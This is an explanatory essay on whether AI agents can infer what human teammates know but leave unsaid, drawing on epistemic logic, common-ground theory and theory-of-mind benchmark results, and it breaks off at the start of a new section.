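# Whether AI agents can reason about what human collaborators know but have not said

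## What it means for a teammate to know something and not say it

A language-model agent is a system that uses a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or sending messages. Such agents now work alongside people, who rarely tell their colleagues every fact, constraint and preference that bears on the work. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) treats this uneven knowledge as a basic feature of human interaction, one that agents will meet as soon as they act as collaborators. Coping with it depends partly on reasoning, because the agent has to work out that a colleague knows something it does not and then act sensibly on that.

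Suppose a company gives an agent a one-line instruction to schedule a database migration for Friday night. A migration moves data to a new structure or machine, and while it runs, other programs cannot write to the tables involved. Bridget, who looks after the finance systems, knows that the payroll job writes to some of those tables on Friday night. She has not mentioned this, and nobody has asked her. The instruction contains nothing about payroll, and the only calendar the agent can open shows Friday night as free. If the agent goes ahead, the payroll job will fail and staff will not be paid on Monday.

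The payroll run is private information, meaning a task-relevant fact that one team member has and another lacks, whether or not it is secret. Bridget would tell anyone who asked. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) formalises the idea by taking everything that follows from what member i privately knows, written φ(d_i), and removing everything that already holds in the public state of the task at time t, written φ(w_t). The remainder, φ(d_i) \ φ(w_t), is the gap between the two, and it shrinks whenever somebody says something useful. The definition idealises people a little, since it assumes they have drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Bridget may know about payroll without having concluded that Friday is a bad night for a migration.

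To reason about the gap, the agent needs some idea of what Bridget knows. Psychologists call the ability to represent what another agent believes, knows, wants or intends theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Both reasons apply to the agent. It sees Bridget's messages and calendar entries but not her knowledge, and whatever it attributes to her should change what it expects her to do when the migration plan reaches her desk. Premack and Woodruff set aside whether the chimpanzee's theory was accurate or complete, but both matter if the agent is to be a useful colleague.

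### Knowing whether, knowing what, and suspecting

Logicians write K_i(p) for "i knows that p". Let a be the agent, b be Bridget, and p the statement that payroll runs on Friday night. At the start, K_b(p) is true and K_a(p) is false. The operators can be nested, so K_a(K_b(p)) means that the agent knows that Bridget knows p. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) lays out the usual account, in which a person considers a number of situations possible and knows p if p holds in all of them. The agent does not know p because nothing it has seen rules out a Friday night without payroll.

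Nested knowledge, or knowledge of what others know, matters because everyone in a group can know a fact without knowing that the others know it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that no other student knows.

"Knowing what a colleague knows" can mean several things, and an agent can manage one of them without the others. The weakest is knowing that the colleague knows *whether* something is true. Suppose an agent wants to know whether payroll runs on Friday (p) and sees in the staff directory that Bridget sets the payroll schedule. It can conclude that she knows the answer, written K_a(K_b(p) ∨ K_b(¬p)), with ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", but it still does not know p itself. The similar formula K_b(p ∨ ¬p) does not capture this, because any competent reasoner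 knows that payroll either runs on Friday or does not. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is on his way to meet Alice for a job interview. Ten minutes beforehand, he knows that Alice can tell by now whether she will be on time, but he cannot tell himself. This kind of knowledge is enough for an agent to know what to ask and whom. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, recalls that early AI researchers already saw the need for it, since a robot that lacks a person's email address must at least know where to look or whom to ask.

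Knowing *what* Bridget knows about p is K_a(K_b(p)). Nobody can know a falsehood, so K_b(p) implies p, and an agent that knows K_b(p) and understands this principle also knows p. For example, the agent might learn that payroll runs on Friday from a note in which Bridget tells a colleague that she will be watching Friday's payroll run. The same inference fails for belief. If Bridget is relying on last year's calendar, the agent can be exactly right about what she believes and still not know whether payroll runs on Friday. An agent seldom has a guarantee that a colleague's belief amounts to knowledge, so reading her correctly usually gives it evidence about payroll that is as good as her sources.

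Both of these presuppose that the agent is thinking about payroll, but in the story it has never considered p at all. Standard epistemic logic has trouble expressing this because its models start from a fixed list of propositions and assume that the list is complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) points out. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* uses a further operator, A_i(x), for "i is aware of x", and lets the logic quantify over facts. Its example is a family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that would help, but he cannot say what they are because he is not aware of them himself. In symbols, this is K_i(∃x(A_j(x) ∧ ¬A_i(x))), which means that i knows there is something that j is aware of and i is not. Putting the quantifier first, as in ∃x K_i(A_j(x) ∧ ¬A_i(x)),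 would instead require one particular fact that i knows j is aware of and i is not.

The migration agent would be close to the doctor's position if it noticed a company rule that sends every weekend database change to Bridget for approval without giving a reason. Somebody once thought she would know something relevant, but the rule may be left over from an old system, so the agent has reason only to suspect that she does. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, dealt with this weaker state, in which an agent is unsure whether it is aware of everything. Their first logic could not represent this doubt, so they revised it to let the list of available propositions differ from one possible situation to another.

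*Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) proves that the agent cannot settle the doubt by searching its own knowledge more carefully. The proof assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, and that if one event implies another, knowing the first brings knowledge of the second. Write Ω for the set of all possible states of the world, K(Ω) for the states in which the agent knows Ω, and ¬K(Ω) for the rest, which are its blind spot. Suppose that in some state the agent knew it was in the blind spot. By the first assumption, that state is in the blind spot. By the second, it is also in K(Ω), because every event implies Ω. No state can be in both, so K(¬K(Ω)) is empty whether or not the agent has a blind spot. Learning a missing fact does not help much either. An agent that finds out about payroll learns that its knowledge was incomplete yesterday, but cannot tell from this whether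 it is complete today.

A strict reading of the theorem would also rule out the family doctor's knowledge. In Halpern and Rêgo's model, the doctor lacks certain concepts but can reason about every situation, while in Rathke's, the agent cannot process some states at all. Halpern and Rêgo's model seems to fit office life better. Their doctor learns of his own ignorance from what he knows about oncologists, and an agent likewise needs some outward sign before it can suspect a gap. Groups with a hidden profile face the same difficulty, since the right option becomes clear only once members pool facts that they hold separately.

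### Why the colleague says nothing

*Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside organisations, attributes most silence at work to circumstances: employees do not know who would benefit from what they know, nothing prompts them to pass it on, and they are too busy to explain it. It treats deliberate withholding separately. An agent sees only an absence of messages in all of these cases, but what will help depends heavily on the cause.

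**Bridget may think the agent already knows.** In January she put the payroll dates in a calendar that the whole finance department can open, and it has not occurred to her that the agent cannot. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use a dinner invitation to show how easily such assumptions go wrong. Ann emails Bob on Monday that they will meet for dinner on Sunday, and Bob reads the message that evening. Bob now knows about the dinner, but Ann cannot assume that he does until she hears from him. If he replies, she learns that he got her message, but he cannot be sure that she got his reply. A phone call would avoid this problem. Bridget has not checked that the agent saw the dates, and she has misjudged the common ground, which is what the parties take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. The agent can easily help by stating what it is working from, for instance that it has seen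 only the operations calendar, so that Bridget can correct it at once.

**She may not see that it matters.** Here Bridget knows that the agent has never heard of the payroll schedule, but she does not know that the migration will lock the tables payroll writes to, so she thinks the schedule is irrelevant to the agent. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, calls this mismatched salience: one party does not realise that the other needs telling, and the other does not know what to ask. Collins, a sociologist of science, was explaining why Western laboratories took some twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. The Moscow experimenters hung the crystal from a very short thread, which wasted fewer trials. A published diagram showed the short thread, but readers could easily take it for a schematic drawing,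 and a Glasgow group realised that the length mattered only when they watched a Moscow colleague at work. An open question such as "is there anything I should know about Friday?" works badly in this case, because Bridget can sincerely answer no. The agent has to tell her which tables it will lock and for how long before she can see that the payroll schedule matters.

**She may be unable to put what she knows into words, or she may have nowhere to say it.** The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), on workers who pass their expertise to AI systems, makes a similar point with Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. The leader of the Glasgow group put patience first when he told Collins what they had learned from their visitor. They would have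 accepted a result that came out the same several times in a morning, whereas the visitor went on varying the set-up by tiny amounts for days. No published procedure had got that across. Bridget may have a similar feel for the months in which payroll overruns, without being able to state a rule. The agent will learn more by showing her some candidate time slots and asking which ones worry her, or by going through the records of past runs with her, than by asking for a general principle. Or she may be able to explain her concern clearly, but the approval form has only a tick box. Then the agent needs to give her another way to tell it, and an ordinary question will do.

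**She may be keeping it back on purpose.** This Friday's payroll might include severance payments for redundancies that the company has not announced, and Bridget might have a duty not to explain. Keeping someone from learning something is a normal aim in communication. In the dinner story, Bob might want his roommate Charlie not to hear of the plan, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues write that goal in the same notation as any other goal. An agent that pressed Bridget for her reasons would put her in a difficult position, and one that guessed the secret and wrote it into the migration ticket would do real damage. The agent can instead ask which nights to avoid, which Bridget can answer without giving the reason. If a colleague hides the payroll run because she wants the migration to fail, however, her answers are poor evidence, and the agent should check the job scheduler's records instead.

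An agent that mistakes a confidential silence for an oversight will pry into something its teammate meant to keep private. If the teammate simply forgot to mention something and the agent assumes they are being discreet, it will not ask for a fact it needs.

### Infer, ask or proceed

The agent can try to *infer* the missing fact. If the payroll tables change late on the last Friday of every month, it can conclude that a job runs then and propose Saturday. This takes none of Bridget's time, but the conclusion may be wrong, and nobody will have checked it. The agent can also *ask* Bridget. A good answer is usually better than a guess, but asking interrupts her and may delay the work by a night, and the agent has to know what to ask about. If it has only a vague suspicion, it can still show her the plan and invite objections. Or it can *proceed* with what it knows, which is reasonable if it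 can reverse the migration in a minute or if the plan is safe whether or not payroll runs. The agent can also combine these options, for example by rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database while it waits for a reply.

An agent that weighs a risk and proceeds looks the same from outside as one that never thought of the risk. The agent in the original story never thought of it, so it had no reason to hesitate, and more skill at migrations would not have given it one. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software quality assurance, states the general limit that contextual information cannot affect an AI tool's results if the tool cannot reach it.

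This matters more as agents work longer with less instruction. A person who reviews every step is likely to notice the word "Friday" and object. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that carry context from one session to the next and act without direct supervision. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR now finds the strongest models able to complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In a week, a human colleague would learn a good deal that a one-line instruction leaves out, some of it by overhearing Bridget. An agent that settles on Friday in its first hour may base days of work on that date before anyone checks. Anthropic also writes that the latest models are more reliable at understanding what users intend and at knowing when to check in, though this is a developer's description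 of its own products.

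## Keeping track of who knows what

An agent can often tell what a colleague knows from what she has had access to. Someone who sat through a meeting knows what the group decided, and someone who was on holiday that week probably does not. The agent has to keep a record of who was present and what each person saw or heard, and update it as people come and go, but it does not need insight into anyone's character.

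The classic test of this ability is the false-belief story. In the version in Wimmer and Perner's *Beliefs about beliefs* (1983), a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes out to play. His mother moves it to a green box while he is away, and the child taking the test has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. None of the children aged three to four got two such stories right, against 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains few of the errors, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly could usually remember where the chocolate was at first.

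The move matters because, if Maxi's belief were true, someone who knew where the chocolate was could point there without thinking about what Maxi believed, as Bloom and German (2000) explain, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In 85% of cases, children who passed also said, correctly, that Maxi would send a friend to the blue box and a rival he wanted to mislead to the green one, where the chocolate really was.

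### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) moved the test from stories to conversations. The benchmark contains 256 small-talk conversations written by a language model and checked by paid workers. In one of them, Kailey steps out for coffee, the others discuss Linda's new golden retriever, and Kailey comes back. The model under test reads the transcript and answers three kinds of question about it. A belief question asks what breed Kailey would think the dog is. An answerability question asks who could correctly say what breed it is, so the model must find the answer and then work out who heard it. An information-access question states that Linda has a golden retriever and asks who knows this, so the model only has to work out who heard it. Each kind comes in two formats, such as a list of names or a yes or no for each person, which makes six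 question types.

All of these questions depend on Kailey having been out of the room. A model that tracks her absence should answer them all correctly, so Kim and colleagues report an "All" score, which counts a set of questions only if every answer is correct. They leave the free-form belief question out of this score when comparing models with people. They call a model's theory of mind "illusory" if it gets some answers right but misses others that need the same reasoning.

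Graduate students in computer science scored 87.5% on this measure. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3%, or 26.6% at best when Kim and colleagues told it to think step by step. A 2026 rerun tested newer models on 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

The improvement is large, but the remaining gap is hard to measure. The rerun used a language model as grader instead of the original scoring rules, and this change may account for part of the rise. The students attempted only 32 sets and got 28 right, so sampling error alone would allow a true human score from about 72% to 95%. Their task was also easier, because Kim and colleagues thought it redundant to ask them the yes-or-no questions. The students answered three questions per set, while the models had to get five types right.

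Other results suggest that models still answer inconsistently. *ABACUS* (2026) scored FANToM questions in pairs about the same person. In the answerability and information-access pairs, the person knows the fact in one case but not the other, so a model that always credits people with knowledge, or never does, fails every pair. Kimi K3, reasoning at maximum effort, got about half of those pairs right, and it got all six answers across the three kinds of question right in only 35% of cases. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), which worked mainly with GPT-4o, found that reliably tracking the state of the conversation removed most of the shortfall on individual questions, but it treats the consistency that "All" measures as a separate ability. A model may therefore need both to keep a good record of who was where and to use that same record however the question is worded.

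### Crediting people with too much or too little

In the rerun, models made opposite mistakes. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins. Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the whole transcript, treated Nathaniel as if he had too. It concluded that he knew about the volunteering, apparently because Josue had told "the group".

In another conversation, Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are talking when Tatianna joins them and explains how she has used her own hardships to help others. Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash is there throughout, but GPT-5.5 would not count him as knowing what was said without an explicit sign that he had taken it in. In the rerun, models were fairly often this cautious when they had to list everyone who knew something, and they left people out.

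When asked to list who knew a piece of information, models in 2023 more often included people who did not know it than left out people who did. Telling them to think step by step reduced the first error but, in most models, increased the second. The instruction seems to have made them less likely to list anyone, including people who were present when the information was shared.

The migration agent usually does more harm by overestimating what people know than by underestimating it. If it assumes that Bridget heard about the table locks in a meeting she actually missed, it won't tell her about them, and she will have no reason to bring up payroll. If it doubts that she took in a message she has already answered, it will tell her the same thing twice. Some doubt is reasonable, since people miss things that others say in front of them, and someone who hasn't answered an email may not have read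 it. Such doubt is less reasonable about Cash, who was taking part in a chat among four people.

Some of the models' "errors" are open to dispute. In one scenario, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to a group that includes Elena. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in, saying that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina does not know the tradition, because she was absent when he described it. A model answered that he believes she does know it, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. A commenter on the rerun objected that the benchmark's answers depend on who had access to the information, while the model's may depend on who the speakers take each other to be. The rerun's author agreed and suggested that graders look at the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer.

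The objection holds for Nina, because the conversation supports the model's reading at least as well as the official one. The model's answer about Nathaniel is still wrong, because he came in after Josue had spoken. Kim and colleagues had already removed about 8.6% of the sets after their workers marked the answers as wrong, so it is not surprising that some flawed sets remain. If there are many, the gap between the best models and human performance is smaller than measured.

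### Following a real team

People working together speak less tidily than the characters in FANToM. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of pairs of people doing a search task. A searcher walked round one floor of a building looking for coloured boxes, while a director elsewhere used an incomplete map to give instructions over an audio link. Six of the recordings, with 1,142 utterances in total, included video from a camera on the searcher's head.

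Three models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a small Gemma model from Google) annotated the transcripts. After each utterance, they recorded what the searcher and the director each believed, what each thought the other believed, and both participants' goals and commitments. Two students did the same from the words alone. A pair of annotators with access to the video produced the reference version, and a language model then listed every point where the other versions differed from it. The counts below are totals across the six dialogues.

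| Annotator | Contradictory beliefs | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| Students without video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |

Two of the models scored better than the students, but the marking makes this result doubtful. Each model judged its own annotations, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the students'. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one dialogue by hand, they found that only 98 of the 187 mismatches reported for the students were real, compared with 147 of 186 for Gemma, 155 of 177 for o3-mini and 383 of 528 for Claude. The students therefore had the fewest real mismatches, but this is not conclusive either, because the check didn't cover mismatches that the judges had missed. The "contradictory beliefs"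 column is also hard to interpret. It counts cases where the searcher and the director hold opposing beliefs about the same thing, but some of these cases may be correct annotations, because a faulty map can lead the two to disagree.

The students and the models differed most clearly in how many unsupported beliefs they attributed, meaning beliefs that the reference version neither confirms nor contradicts. The students made 233 such attributions and the models between 446 and 1,510. For example, a model might record that the searcher now intends to follow the director's instructions when the annotators with video saw no change in her goals. That example is harmless, but an agent that makes so many unsupported assumptions about what Bridget thinks could easily rely on an approval she never gave. The study covers only six dialogues and models from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these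 attributions.

The students' own mistakes matter too. Some of what the searcher saw and did not mention was private information, like Bridget's payroll run. No one could recover it from the transcript, even by paying careful attention to who heard what.

### From right answers to understanding

High scores on such tests invite the argument that the model answers these questions, so it understands what its partner knows. Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

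1. The model correctly answers questions about who knows what.
2. It could not do this unless it kept track of what each person had access to.
3. A model that keeps track of this for the people in a transcript will also do so for the person it works with.

Under FANToM's strict scoring, models' answers were mostly wrong in 2023 and are now right perhaps two times in three. To test whether a model could succeed without tracking who has access to which information, researchers change a story slightly so that a memorised pattern gives the wrong answer.

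Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 on altered versions of stories that the psychologist Michal Kosinski had used to argue that language models might have acquired theory of mind. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. The model still gave a 95% probability that she would believe this when the bag was transparent, 98% when she could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark would think the cat was in the basket, although he had just taken it out. In one case, an extra space in the prompt changed the answer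 the model rated most likely.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a machine solves a hundred problems such as 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. The comparison fits GPT-3.5, whose answers seem to have followed the label regardless of the rest of the story.

Later models fail less often, and for different reasons. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that GPT-4 got stories with a transparent container right only about 20% of the time. Explaining that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised the figure to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. GPT-4 could apparently work out what she believed once it was told that she had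 recognised the contents, but it failed to make the everyday inference that a person who looks at a see-through container knows what is in it.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations, in case models had seen the published ones in training. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini passed most of them, including the transparent container with a misleading label. They nearly all failed two versions of the cat story, now about a flower. In one the containers are transparent, and in the other the flower sits *on* a chest and then *on* a suitcase, in plain view. Claude remarked in its reasoning that this was a classic false-belief task and gave the old location.

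That remark looks like pattern-matching, but the wording of the stories is partly responsible. In them, Adu comes back into the room not knowing what happened while he was away, but there is no mention of him looking around, as there was in Ullman's version with "on". A reader could reasonably take the question to be about what Adu expects as he walks in, in which case the old location is correct. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue more generally that altered stories can test other kinds of reasoning along with theory of mind. They also warn that success on published stories may mean little, because developers can keep training a model on each new set of test items.

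One way to avoid both problems is to look inside the model. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They used pairs of stories, such as one in which a character misses a change and one in which she sees it. They copied the output of a single head from one story to the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of heads responded when a belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer.

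Mostly the same heads did this for an outdated photograph and for a program variable that keeps its old value after the original has changed. A signal taken from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs as strongly as one taken from the belief stories. This is evidence against the model having only memorised a plot about a moved object. It also suggests that the model treats a person's outdated belief much as it treats any outdated record, although Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that it does something extra for beliefs. Whether that counts as reasoning about a mind depends on the standard one sets, but being able to tell when Bridget's understanding of the project is out of date is useful to an agent either way.

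### The observer and the participant

The remaining premise, that the ability carries over to the model's own partner, is the weakest. A model taking FANToM has read everything, so it knows the breed of Linda's dog and has to recognise that Kailey does not. The migration agent is in the reverse position, because Bridget knows a fact about payroll that the agent does not know and has not read anywhere.

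The two positions lead to different mistakes. An observer tends to assume that other people know what it knows, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with Nathaniel. A participant may assume that what it has read is all there is to know, as the migration agent did with a one-line instruction and a calendar. A high score on FANToM shows that a model can often avoid the first mistake, but is little evidence of whether it can avoid the second. FANToM's questions also name the fact at issue and ask directly who knows it, so they test literal theory of mind (answering such questions correctly) rather than functional theory of mind (acting suitably without being prompted).

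Tracking who had access to what information can still help an agent that is a participant. If the staff calendar shows that Bridget attended a finance meeting on Tuesday and the agent has no notes from it, the agent can conclude that she knows what was decided there, and ask her. But the agent has to notice its own absence. FANToM makes absences easy to spot because its characters say when they are leaving for coffee and when they have returned, whereas nobody tells the agent when the finance team discusses Friday's payroll over lunch.

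## Common ground and what people leave out

After that lunch, the finance team can write "the Friday run" without explaining it, because people leave out what they think the other person already knows. This information they presume is shared is called common ground, and Bridget misjudges it if she thinks the agent has seen her payroll dates. Stalnaker (2002) traces the phrase to lectures by the philosopher Paul Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives Stalnaker's later definition of common ground as a body of information "presumed to be shared by the parties to a discourse".

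The presumption can be wrong, and it can survive even when one party knows it is wrong. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob may just answer, because a correction would interrupt the conversation, and for the moment they both talk as if the baby were a boy. An agent should therefore be careful with unchallenged premises. If it writes to Bridget "since Friday night is free, I'll start at ten" and she replies only about the hour, she may not have considered whether Friday night is free.

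### Knowing the same thing and knowing it together

Two people have mutual knowledge of a fact, in the usual sense, if each knows it. They have common knowledge, as Aumann (1976) defines it in *Agreeing to Disagree*, if each also knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. In the notation used earlier, mutual knowledge is K_a(p) ∧ K_b(p), and common knowledge adds K_a(K_b(p)), K_b(K_a(p)), K_a(K_b(K_a(p))) and every longer chain. The philosopher David Lewis had already analysed the idea in *Convention* (1969).

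If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately that she will be in town tomorrow, they have only mutual knowledge, because each knows about the visit but doesn't know that the other does. If she sends one email to both of them, her visit becomes common ground, and Fred can ask Barney "where shall we take her?" without first explaining that she is coming.

The longer chains can matter too. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) gives an example in which Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob circles the correction, and Ann later sees the circle without his knowing. If Ann now asks Bob whether he has ever seen the film showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*. They both know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob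 knows, but Bob does not know that Ann knows.

Clark and Marshall show how to build a case like this for a chain of any length. So Ann seems to have to check infinitely many conditions before she can safely say "the film", yet people say such things within seconds. Stopping after four steps still leaves 30 separate propositions to check for two people, and more than 11,000 for a group of ten, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Clark and Marshall also remark that people can easily lose track of anything more complicated than the fourth step.

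Their way out, which they take from Lewis, is that a single situation can support the whole chain at once. A and B have common knowledge of p if there is some state of affairs G such that:

1. A and B both have reason to believe that G holds.
2. G indicates to both of them that each has reason to believe this.
3. G indicates to both of them that p.

Suppose Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. This scene is G, the basis for their common knowledge that the candle is there. From it they could work out any step in the chain of what each knows about the other's knowledge, such as that Ann knows that Bob knows the candle is there, so they do not need to work through the chain itself.

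### Three grounds for assuming that someone knows

Clark and Marshall, who use "mutual knowledge" for what Lewis and Aumann call common knowledge, describe three main things that can serve as G. The weaker the evidence people have, the more they have to assume.

Shared surroundings give the strongest evidence of common ground. When Ann sees a candle in front of her and Bob, she has to assume only that he is looking at it when she is, paying attention, and rational. If they looked at the candle an hour ago, she must also assume that he remembers it.

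Earlier talk is a slightly weaker basis for common ground. Once Ann has said that she bought a candle yesterday, she can call it "the candle", as long as Bob heard her, understood her and still remembers.

Community membership lets even strangers assume shared knowledge. If two people both know that they are psychiatrists, each can take Freud's theory for granted with the other. This requires common knowledge that both belong to the community, and everyone in the community must know the fact in question. People often combine community membership with other grounds for assuming shared knowledge. Ann can say that she bought a candle but "the wick" had broken off, because she has mentioned the candle and everyone knows that candles have wicks.

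### How people check that they have understood each other

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the word "grounding" for the process by which people add what they say to their common ground. Each contribution has a presentation phase, in which one person says something for the other to consider, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he had not yet succeeded in asking the question when he first spoke it.

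Understanding is never perfect, so people aim to meet what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, where both parties believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. The amount of evidence they need depends on what is at stake. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don arranging to meet Michael at a restaurant. Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood if Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters whether Michael is late.

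People usually look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. This evidence could be a nod, continued attention, or a next remark that would make sense only from someone who had understood. An agent that replies "Done" gives Bridget rather poor evidence, since she learns that it did something but not what it assumed.

Clark and Brennan also hold that people try to minimise their combined work, the principle of least collaborative effort. It often takes less work overall to say something rough and let the listener respond than to compose a perfect message. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), pairs of people identified abstract figures over several rounds. One speaker first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the sixth round called it just "the ice skater".

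On this view, a one-line instruction such as "Schedule the migration for Friday night" may be a first attempt by someone who expects to hear back if anything is missing, rather than a sign of carelessness. An agent that treats it as a complete specification skips the checking that the writer left to it.

### Estimating what a message leaves out

If Bridget is working with an AI agent and leaves out what she thinks they both know, the missing facts are among those she would expect a colleague in its position to know. She will state roughly the facts she considers relevant and thinks the agent lacks. The omissions that cause trouble are the relevant facts she wrongly thinks the agent knows.

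The agent cannot list those facts, but it can consider why Bridget might assume they are shared. It can work out what everyone who uses the finance database knows, which calendars and channels people on the project normally have open, and what the team discussed before the agent joined, then compare this with what it can see. If it finds that most of her colleagues can open a finance calendar and it cannot, that calendar is a likely place for missing facts.

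Bridget's wording can also reveal what she assumes. Clark and Marshall, adapting an account by the linguist John Hawkins, say that a speaker who uses "the" directs the listener to look for the thing in a set of objects they both know about. If Bridget writes "keep clear of the run" and the agent cannot tell which run she means, it has learned that there is a run and that she thinks it can work out which. An agent that picks a plausible run and carries on ignores this evidence. However, an unfamiliar "the" does not always indicate a gap in shared knowledge. A visitor driving through a new town can wonder where "the city hall" is, because everyone knows that towns of that size have one.

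This method cannot explain two kinds of silence. If Bridget does not realise that the migration affects payroll, then payroll is outside R. She may also deliberately withhold a fact that is in R but not in S.

### When the agent lacks the history

The method works only if the agent can tell what Bridget presumes, and people are used to presuming things about other people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that chatbots have no home town, degree or past jobs, so they can build only limited common ground from shared experience. It also says that the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with people is that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can talk to it about quarks as she would to a colleague.

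This seems too strong as a claim about knowledge. A current model has extensive knowledge of physics and database engineering. But common ground also requires the physicist to know that she can count on that knowledge, and she doesn't. She will probably explain too much, which wastes a little time. The more dangerous error is to assume that the agent also has local knowledge, such as what everyone on Bridget's floor has picked up in their first month. The agent may sound so competent that she makes this assumption.

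People may also assume that an agent remembers an earlier conversation when it doesn't. Bridget may remember explaining the payroll schedule to "the agent" in March, but the current session has no record of that conversation. This should happen less often with agents that carry context from one session to the next, but they still have no memory of conversations they weren't part of.

### Speakers who go by what they know themselves

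The method also assumes that Bridget keeps track of what the agent shares with her. The psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues doubted that people do this reliably. They argued that people often plan what to say from their own knowledge and use common ground only afterwards, to correct mistakes. In a 1996 experiment by William Horton and Keysar, speakers described a figure on a screen to a listener. A second figure next to it invited comparisons such as "the small circle", but sometimes only the speaker could see this second figure. Speakers with plenty of time used such comparisons more when the listener could see it too. When speakers had to hurry, this difference disappeared.

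Keysar's group found that when a speaker's words fitted an object only the listener could see, the listener still looked at it and sometimes reached for it.

Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell replied in 2003 that the hidden object in those experiments had often matched the words best. If a partner asks for the small candle and the smallest of three is hidden from her, the hidden candle fits her words better than the one she means. When they made the hidden and visible objects fit equally well, listeners favoured the visible one from very early on, though the hidden one still distracted them. This suggests that people use common ground from the start, as one cue among several.

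Clark and Marshall accepted that speakers sometimes misjudge what their listeners know. Ann may guess, even wildly, at what Bob knows, and correct herself when he looks puzzled. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews studies by Robert Krauss and Susan Fussell in which speakers overestimated what others knew, began with minimal descriptions and relied on feedback to fix them.

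If Keysar is even partly right, a hurried Bridget may leave out payroll because it is so familiar to her, even though she knows the agent is new. The agent should then consider what is routine for her, as well as what she would expect a colleague to know. It also cannot treat her silence as a sign that she has checked. A listener's puzzled look can prompt a hurried speaker to add what is missing, but an agent that always returns a plausible plan gives her no such signal.

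### Whether models can pool what they know by talking

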